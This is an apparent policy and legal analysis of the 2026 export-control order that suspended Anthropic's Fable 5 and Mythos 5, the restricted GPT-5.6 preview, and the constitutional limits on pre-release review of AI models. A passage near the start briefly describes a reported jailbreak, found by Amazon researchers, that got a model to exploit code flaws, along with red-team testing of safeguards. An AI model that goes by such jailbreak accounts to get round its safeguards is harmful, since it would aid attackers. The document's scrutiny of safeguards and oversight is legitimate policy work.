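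A company has few ways to challenge an export control in court. People who think a federal agency has acted unlawfully usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that skipped a required public comment period. The U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from those provisions, apart from certain penalty proceedings.

Judges still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority under the statute. In 2022, a Chinese textile company on one of BIS's blacklists argued in the federal appeals court in Washington that the bureau had exceeded its powers. The court required the company to show an extreme legal error, and the company lost. A developer in the same position probably couldn't win just by showing that the technical evidence against its model was thin.

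### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

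The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) both identify its legal basis as a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and a section of the act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1).

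Section 744.22 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach foreign military intelligence. The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries in two other groups. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Mayer Brown accepts that this fear had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking ability. But Lutnick's order applied worldwide, including, for example, to a bank in France or a student in Japan, and the firm calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

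Section 4817 covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a license, but the text in the U.S. Code applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which describes a process with a public comment period. Neither legal analysis mentions any such identification of Anthropic's models, one of which had been public for three days. If there was none, Section 4817 looks like a weak basis for the order.

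### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other models could find them too. Before the release, Anthropic, the U.S. government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

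Anthropic argued that recalling models over flaws of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules.

The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the warning, according to a senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't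 based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

The government has not released that evaluation, so outsiders can't check it. When pressed on who did the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That is Anthropic's description, and the researchers may have considered one gap serious even if they thought the safeguards were strong overall. Still, the reported agreement is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban. The two accounts aren't fully incompatible, since a company can respond badly to a warning about a minor flaw.

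Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order. With the supply-chain dispute still in court, observers could reasonably suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic, but no public evidence establishes that they were.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," and Fable 5 remained restricted.

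In a third letter, dated June 30, he dropped the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

The government published no list of conditions. Lutnick wrote vaguely on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says that, besides adding the filter against the Amazon technique, it promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and show the government its threat reports before publishing them.

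Officials could force a company to act even though capabilities were hard to measure. They had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and the classified test ordered on June 2 did not yet exist. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that officials had left alone. Anthropic's fix was easier to check because testers could retry the reported attack against the new filter.

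No court ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate it. Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

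### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the administration got OpenAI to hold back a model without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Axios calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release.

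The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting access at the government's request. In a memo to employees, Sam Altman wrote that officials were approving access "customer by customer," Quartz (2026) reports.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI describes its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI plainly disliked the arrangement, though. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default," because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. On July 8, the administration agreed to a broad launch, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day.

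An informal request delayed general access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days, not much less than the 18 days that a legal order kept Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI might have agreed even without the example of that order, to keep good relations with the government, but it made the decision two weeks after Anthropic lost its best product in a single evening.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

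Fable 5 users type a prompt and receive an answer while the model stays on a server. If that exchange isn't an export, Commerce had no power to require a license for it. Rozenshtein suggests that the government might be controlling the model's weights, its answers, or any access to it.

Model weights are the easiest to fit into export control law, because a company that hands them over has transferred the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people the company might need to fix the problem.

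The model's answers are a more promising target for export controls. The act's definition of technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item. A working exploit might qualify if it helped someone build a hacking tool that the regulations already control. This could justify restricting certain answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model and named no such tool. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has requested exist only potentially, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

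The government's position is weakest on remote access. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

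Commerce could answer that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model through distillation, in which they send it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. The regulations still don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so the mere possibility of extracting something valuable hasn't been enough before.

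A narrower order would have had a stronger legal basis. A 2021 Bureau of Industry and Security rule restricts both exports to certain foreign military intelligence users and Americans' support for them. Because the rule covers support, Commerce might not have to prove that access to a model is an export. It could tell a developer to cut off anyone linked to those users, but it couldn't use the rule to cut off Legion's staff in Canada.

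### Whether the same tool could support routine review

Suppose Commerce sent every developer a similar letter before each major release, then granted a license once CAISI had tested the model. The act lets the department attach conditions to licenses and suspend them. For a company that sells worldwide and employs many foreign researchers, this would be nearly as strong as a pre-approval requirement, and Congress would not have to pass a new law.

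The power over domestic releases would be fragile, however. It worked in June because Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer with reliable checks could release a model to Americans on schedule while it waited for a license to serve everyone else. Officials could still hinder the developer by including its foreign employees in the restriction, but they couldn't directly control releases to American customers.

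Export controls would be least dependable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Published weights presumably fall under the exemption for published technology. BIS might argue that it can require a license before publication, while the weights are still private. The developer would answer that the exemption exists to let people publish.

A developer would also have difficulty testing the program's legality. Anthropic never sued over the export order, and HSF Kramer takes the episode as a sign that cooperation may bring faster results than litigation. In the company's fight over its supply-chain designation, which involved different statutes, almost six months passed before a California judge struck down one of the designation's two legal bases. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that "the empty invocation of national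 security is not a blank check." Constitutional claims can therefore succeed, but competitors might overtake a developer that waited that long to release a model.

That delay makes a letter an effective threat, but a letter is not a good basis for a permanent program. One adverse ruling on remote access could end the program for every cloud-hosted model.

Commerce could improve on secret letters by publishing a general rule, which would give developers a threshold to plan around. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that aren't yet on the control list, once the government has decided which technical features concern it. Before publishing a rule, Commerce would have to choose a test, a computing budget and a cut-off. It didn't have to make those choices when it wrote to one company about one jailbreak. Publishing a threshold also wouldn't make remote access count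 as an export.

The act's statement of policy fits poorly with controls on every new frontier model. It says officials should use export controls only after full consideration of the economic effects, and that unilateral controls generally work less well on items widely available from foreign sources. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage customers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. A license requirement is easier to defend for a model well ahead of anything available abroad than for one that only matches foreign models.

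### Is this "de facto licensing"?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the June framework is voluntary "in name only." He writes that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export order showed other developers what might happen if they refused, and the government's approval of GPT-5.6 made the practice routine. Conner adds that because the rules are secret, a president could give an ally early access to a powerful model and deny it to an opponent without anyone finding out.

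Kessler's testimony supports him. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's pathway. Because Kessler administers export controls, his answer comes close to saying that participation isn't voluntary.

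The disclaimer in the June executive order covers only that order's section on review, and Commerce claimed a different authority for the export order. The disclaimer therefore did not make the export order illegal. The two orders are hard to reconcile as policy, but Conner goes too far when he calls the export order a "stark contradiction" of the executive order.

Others treat the episode as an emergency measure, justified or botched. Sacks says officials acted only after a company refused to deal with an urgent threat. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, says the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, and rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against its allies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is much more critical but also sees an overreaction to one event. It argues that all software has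 flaws that need patching, and that this is not a national security crisis.

The controls were brief and applied to one company, which fits the emergency view. But a lack of similar shutdowns since June would be weak evidence that the threat has faded. People noticed the June letter because millions of customers lost access. If Commerce sent a confidential letter about an unreleased model, the public might see only a later launch date.

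"Licensing" was the correct term for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, but it describes the wider arrangement less well. Under a licensing system, a company knows that it must apply, and usually what it must show. OpenAI had no such duty in June and broke no law by planning an open launch. The administration made a request backed by a credible threat, which can cause the same delay as licensing but leaves a developer unable to tell a suggestion from an order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes a similar point about the 30-day access period. Developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but know they may face legal and financial retaliation.

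Members of both parties were uneasy at Kessler's hearing. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic. He wants Congress to grant a clear temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

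### A purpose-built emergency power

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, proposes such a power in more detail. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, argues that Congress has to create an expert evaluator and a power to restrict models together. Officials who have only the evaluator will keep using laws that don't fit, such as export controls, while a power to restrict models may be used without sound evidence if there is no evaluator.

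He would therefore create a statutory review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. Developers would go through a 30-day review before release, with third-party validation and written findings. If a threat were credible and acute, the agency could also start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish or deliver a full written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

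The agency would match the remedy to the danger:

- for a narrow jailbreak, a patch and monitoring
- for a moderate increase in what attackers can do, narrower access and better logging
- for a high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass, temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them
- for an acute national security threat, an emergency order and classified review

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, the agency would have required a patch in June and left Fable 5 available. If Sacks is right, the agency could have restricted the model but would have had to explain why.

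Rasser expects the objection that nobody can assess a frontier model in 72 hours. He replies that the agency would only be checking one claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. That is convincing for a reported jailbreak, which testers can try to reproduce on several models in an afternoon, but it would be less convincing for a vague intelligence warning. The emergency power also depends on the routine review, so Congress couldn't easily adopt that power alone and expect the same speed.

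He also responds to the concern that the industry would capture such an agency. In June, he writes, a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown with no independent check and no public record. He argues that an agency with fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules and mandatory findings would be an improvement. Amazon isn't a typical competitor, because it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but his point about access to officials doesn't depend on Amazon's motives.

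The proposal would be more orderly than the June process, but not necessarily faster. If the agency had begun a 72-hour review on June 12 and then issued a temporary order, officials could have taken until about July 15 to deliver their written determination, whereas the actual controls ended on June 30. The graduated remedies also require someone to distinguish "moderate" from "high" danger, and developers would dispute those labels whenever a product launch depended on them.

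CAISI's limited money and staff are another obstacle. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30. CAISI has $10 million now, and he cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped center and a proposal for $100 million.

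## What the courts would ask of a review statute

If Congress passed a law that clearly required review before release, a developer suing to block it would have little basis for a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The developer could still argue that Congress had no power to pass the law, that the government's test is arbitrary, or that the law violates the developer's rights to free speech, fair procedure and property. No court has ruled on a statute of this kind, so the nearest precedents concern leaded gasoline, film censorship, wind farms and pesticides.

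### Congress's power and the agency's discretion

Congress can regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana that Californians grew at home for their own medical use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. Congress's power to regulate the nationwide sale of access to a model is much clearer.

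A developer's best reply would rely on *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which five justices agreed that the commerce power doesn't let Congress make people buy health insurance. A laboratory that used its model only internally, or a university that gave away its weights, could say that it had never entered a market. The reply is weak because training a frontier model is itself an activity that uses chips, data centers and networks in many states. A drafter could weaken it further by limiting the law to developers that use interstate networks or equipment and including findings on what cyberattacks cost the economy.

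Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle," meaning a general policy to pursue and limits on its authority. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications carriers to subsidize service for groups such as rural and low-income customers. An advocacy group argued that the law needed a numerical cap. The Court disagreed, 6–3. It read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, and noted that the statute specified whom to help and what kinds of service to fund. It also allowed Congress to define the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the commission would redefine as technology advanced.

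That helps a review law, whose threshold would need frequent revision. Congress could describe the danger, such as the ability to take over a power company's network without expert help, and let the agency choose the tasks, the number of runs and the cut-off. Telling the agency to block "unsafe" models without defining the term would be riskier, but even that might survive. A Harvard Law Review article on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and says the Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the Court is losing interest in tightening the doctrine because it has found other ways to restrain agencies.

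A law that relied on private evaluators would raise a separate question about how much regulatory power private parties may hold. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. Four years later it approved one under which private parties only made recommendations to an agency. In 2025 it upheld a Federal Communications Commission program in which a private company calculates the figures behind carriers' payments, because the commission can revise those figures. The FRONTIER Act's use of licensed verifiers would be legally safe if Commerce could accept, change or reject their conclusions. A law that made a verifier's recommendation binding on its own would be easier to challenge.

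Until 2024, judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a law covered any "substantially modified" model without defining the phrase, a judge would decide whether a month of extra training counted, and might well disagree with the agency. But the Court also said that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion to define a term. A drafter should therefore have the agency define covered models by regulation, as the American AI Security Act does, instead of leaving the key terms vague and hoping judges will defer to the agency.

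### What judges require of an uncertain test

A developer would also attack the benchmark as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said an agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important parts of the problem, and explain how the facts support its choice.

For a hacking test, the agency would have to explain how the tasks resemble attacks that matter, why it chose a particular harness and computing budget, and why the cut-off is 50 successes in 100 runs instead of 30. Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points on a different kind of benchmark. If developers showed a similar effect on the hacking test, the agency would have to respond.

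The government would not have to prove that the test was right about every model. In the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, under a statute covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, a maker of lead additives, argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm from car exhaust, and the agency had none. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority read "endanger" to mean a risk of harm, and allowed the agency to rely on suggestive and conflicting studies as long as it explained its conclusions.

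The Supreme Court was even more deferential in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, though it acknowledged that this was uncertain. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption and said courts must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science."

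In *Baltimore Gas*, the nuclear commission was discounting a danger, so the ruling would help officials who cleared a model on weak evidence as much as officials who held one back. Courts still owe agencies this deference after *Loper Bright*. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about the environmental review of a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court said that judges interpret statutes for themselves but still defer to agencies on scientific and predictive judgments.

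Courts ask whether an agency was honest about the uncertainty and reasoned sensibly from what it knew. This is a legal answer to the argument that AI capabilities are too hard to measure, but a limited one, partly because much depends on the wording of the statute. In the 1980 benzene case, the Supreme Court threw out a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical that everyone agreed could cause cancer, because officials had not first found a significant risk at existing levels. A law covering models that "could enable" a serious attack would require much less evidence than Anthropic's draft bill, which requires a near-term risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

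Judges also reject a measure that clearly doesn't fit its subject. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the agency used a computer model of how gases spread to classify an industrial chemical as high-risk. The chemical isn't normally a gas, and the agency couldn't justify applying the model to it, so the appeals court in Washington struck down the classification. A regulator who judged an AI model's biological danger by a written quiz could face the same objection, particularly after a laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no measurable help.

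In the first AI case to raise these questions, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government twice. In March 2026, she temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic and found its supply-chain designation likely arbitrary and capricious, according to *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. At a hearing in July, government lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque," according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, and she again ruled against them. The case involved punishment of a critic, so it is weak evidence of how she would treat a carefully explained benchmark. But it suggests that officials can't use the opacity of models as a substitute for evidence.

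Courts can also stop deferring to the government on uncertain science when a law restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling them to children. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and held that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous evidence wasn't enough. If a developer persuaded a court to treat its model as speech, the difficulty of measuring the model's capabilities could therefore count against the government.

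### Whether a model is speech

Judges have disagreed about First Amendment protection for computer code since the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they read it to exchange and test ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further, treating all source code as protected, though it said judges should consider the code's function when assessing a regulation.

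Programmers write source code, but people don't write or normally read a model's weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares weights to object code and concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them, but probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents the study as "a starting point." The study wrongly states that *Bernstein* denied protection to object code; the panel expressly left that question open.

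The most important recent ruling on code is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a Third Circuit case about files for 3D-printing guns. Writing for the court, Judge Krause (2026) rejected the idea that all code is speech and held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A court must look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files expressed.

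Under this approach, a developer would have to show how a review burdened particular expression. Model weights alone look functional, since a computer runs them and nobody reads them. The developer could answer that a language model, unlike gun files, exists to produce sentences for people to read. Krause's approach leaves room for that argument because it depends on what the code communicates.

The law may soon change. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code even without further signs of expression, and says the appeals courts are split. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed one on November 25. As of early December, the Court had not said whether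 it would take the case.

Developers have a stronger First Amendment claim for a model's answers than for its weights. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) relies on two doctrines: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and companies have a right to make editorial choices, which he thinks include choosing training data and setting guardrails. He cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for the second. In that case, the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they curate posts under their own content rules. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) also applies *Moody* to language models.

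*Moody* helps developers less than this suggests. The Court didn't decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that letting an AI tool make decisions might weaken the link to anyone's protected expression. In a suit brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties have since agreed to settle, and *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes the question as unresolved.

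Even if a model's answers are speech, the government could defend a review aimed at what the model can do. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech but aren't aimed at its content, which means the law must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit used this standard to uphold a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used it to uphold a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell or shut down its American business. The Court gave weight to Congress's predictions about how China might use Americans' data.

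A hacking test would fit this reasoning well because the reviewer checks whether software breaks into a computer. A biology test is harder to defend because the reviewer would be judging written instructions that a person reads. Mark and Scher expect courts might apply strict scrutiny to such a restriction, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

They think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress bar Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the training would lead to an attack. But that law covered help given directly to known terrorist organizations, while a general-purpose model goes to millions of ordinary users. The legally safest statute would let the government delay a release only over hacking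 risks, and would require only access and reporting for biological risks.

### Prior restraint

A law that stops someone from speaking until an official agrees is a prior restraint, and courts are more hostile to it than to punishment afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design in 1979, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

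No benchmark could show that harm was certain enough to meet Stewart's standard. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing scheme would face a less demanding one, because courts accept some permit systems that have procedural safeguards. The main source of those safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore theater owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that a censorship system must meet three conditions:

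- the censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it
- any ban before the court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit
- the court must decide promptly

Later cases suggest how long "brief" is. In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which administrative review could take 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court. In 1971 it upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading into it a limit of 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it. By those standards, a 30-day review is somewhat long, and the 60 days possible under the American AI Security Act would be too long. A government lawyer would answer that testing a model takes weeks, while a censor can watch a film in two hours.

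The *Freedman* rules might not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that the city didn't have to go to court each time it refused a permit for a large gathering in a park, because it didn't base its decisions on what people wanted to say. The city still needed clear standards and effective court review, and its rules required a decision within 28 days. If a court considered a hacking test equally neutral about content, a 30-day wait would look ordinary.

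Drafters shouldn't count on that, because they can easily add the *Freedman* safeguards. A statute could give the agency 30 days to test a model and require it to ask a federal judge for any further delay. It could put the burden of proof on the agency and give the judge perhaps two weeks to rule.

The deadline for the judge matters because ordinary lawsuits are slow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, although it agreed the case needed a quick decision. The final ruling came on September 25, more than five months later. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing a provisional stop could, for up to 45 days, bring only constitutional claims, so a stop based on a plainly mistaken test result might last the whole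 period.

### Approval as leverage over what models say

An official who can keep a product off the market can ask for concessions unrelated to safety. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) expects an American review to expand in this way. He writes that the government might require a guardrail against building cyber weapons today, and that a later administration might require an explanation of why a model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, where regulators turned a registration requirement into something like a license by withholding approval until models satisfied them on ideology as well as safety.

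China's rules require AI services to reflect "core socialist values," and an American court would surely strike down such a condition. But an official can also apply political pressure without putting it in writing. The federal government already showed an interest in the politics of AI models in July 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality." A developer might also trade favors for approval. The Brennan Center says some developers have made large donations to Trump or projects linked to him while lobbying for regulatory exemptions.

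The Supreme Court dealt with a similar danger in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988). An Ohio city let its mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks on almost any ground he thought reasonable. The Court held that a newspaper could challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit, because publishers who depend on an official's goodwill may censor themselves, and nobody can tell why an article never appeared. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously held that officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike.

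In August, a court applied these principles to an AI company when it ruled for Anthropic on its retaliation claim. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal. Anthropic had unusually good evidence, because officials had attacked it on social media and complained in their own records about its conduct in the press. A developer whose only evidence was that its review took longer than a rival's would have trouble proving retaliation.

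A statute can make this kind of pressure harder to apply and easier to detect. It could limit reviewers to a fixed list of capabilities, forbid approval conditions about a model's opinions, and require written reasons for every request to change a model. Congress's auditors could compare how long the agency took to review different companies' models. A fixed deadline would help most, because an official who can't withhold permission indefinitely has less to bargain with.

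### Secret criteria and evidence

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law demands. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reading of its rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but canceled the company's fine, because the company couldn't have learned of that reading from the published rule. Fining a developer for failing to submit a model would create the same problem if the threshold for submission were secret.

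A rule can be fair in this sense even if what it covers is hard to measure. Krause's opinion applies a Supreme Court distinction between a fact that is hard to prove, which is acceptable, and uncertainty about what fact must be proved. A rule covering models that take over a specified network in half of 100 runs gives fair notice, even if testers sometimes get the count wrong. A rule covering models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability is much more doubtful, because it doesn't specify what has to be proved.

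Congress could meet this requirement and still keep test questions secret. Federal law generally protects people from rules the government should have published but didn't, unless they had actual and timely notice of them. The agency could therefore publish the trigger for submitting a model and give the more sensitive details to cleared employees at each developer.

A developer that faces a restriction must also be able to respond to the evidence. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that Ralls should have received notice, seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it before losing its property. The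 court didn't question the president's judgment about national security.

Judge Lin applied a similar principle in August. According to the law firm Jones Walker, her ruling rested on three independent grounds, one of which was that the government had in effect permanently debarred Anthropic without prior notice. The Commerce Department's June export letter, which Anthropic says gave no specific details of the danger, would be hard to defend under *Ralls*.

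*Ralls* protected property that the company already owned, so a developer waiting for a license might have a weaker claim. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible but advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. *Ralls* also gives no right to classified evidence. If nearly everything about a hacking test were classified, the developer might learn only that its model had failed. A statute could require an unclassified summary, let the developer's cleared lawyers see the full results, and let the judge examine the rest in private. This would also make the reviews more accurate, since developers are often best placed to notice a fault in the test setup.

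### Trade secrets

A developer that had to give officials its model's weights or training methods could also bring a property claim. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about data that pesticide makers had to submit before they could sell a product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. Monsanto had a claim for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not for later data, because by then the law specified how the EPA could use and disclose the data and the company still submitted it in return for permission to sell.

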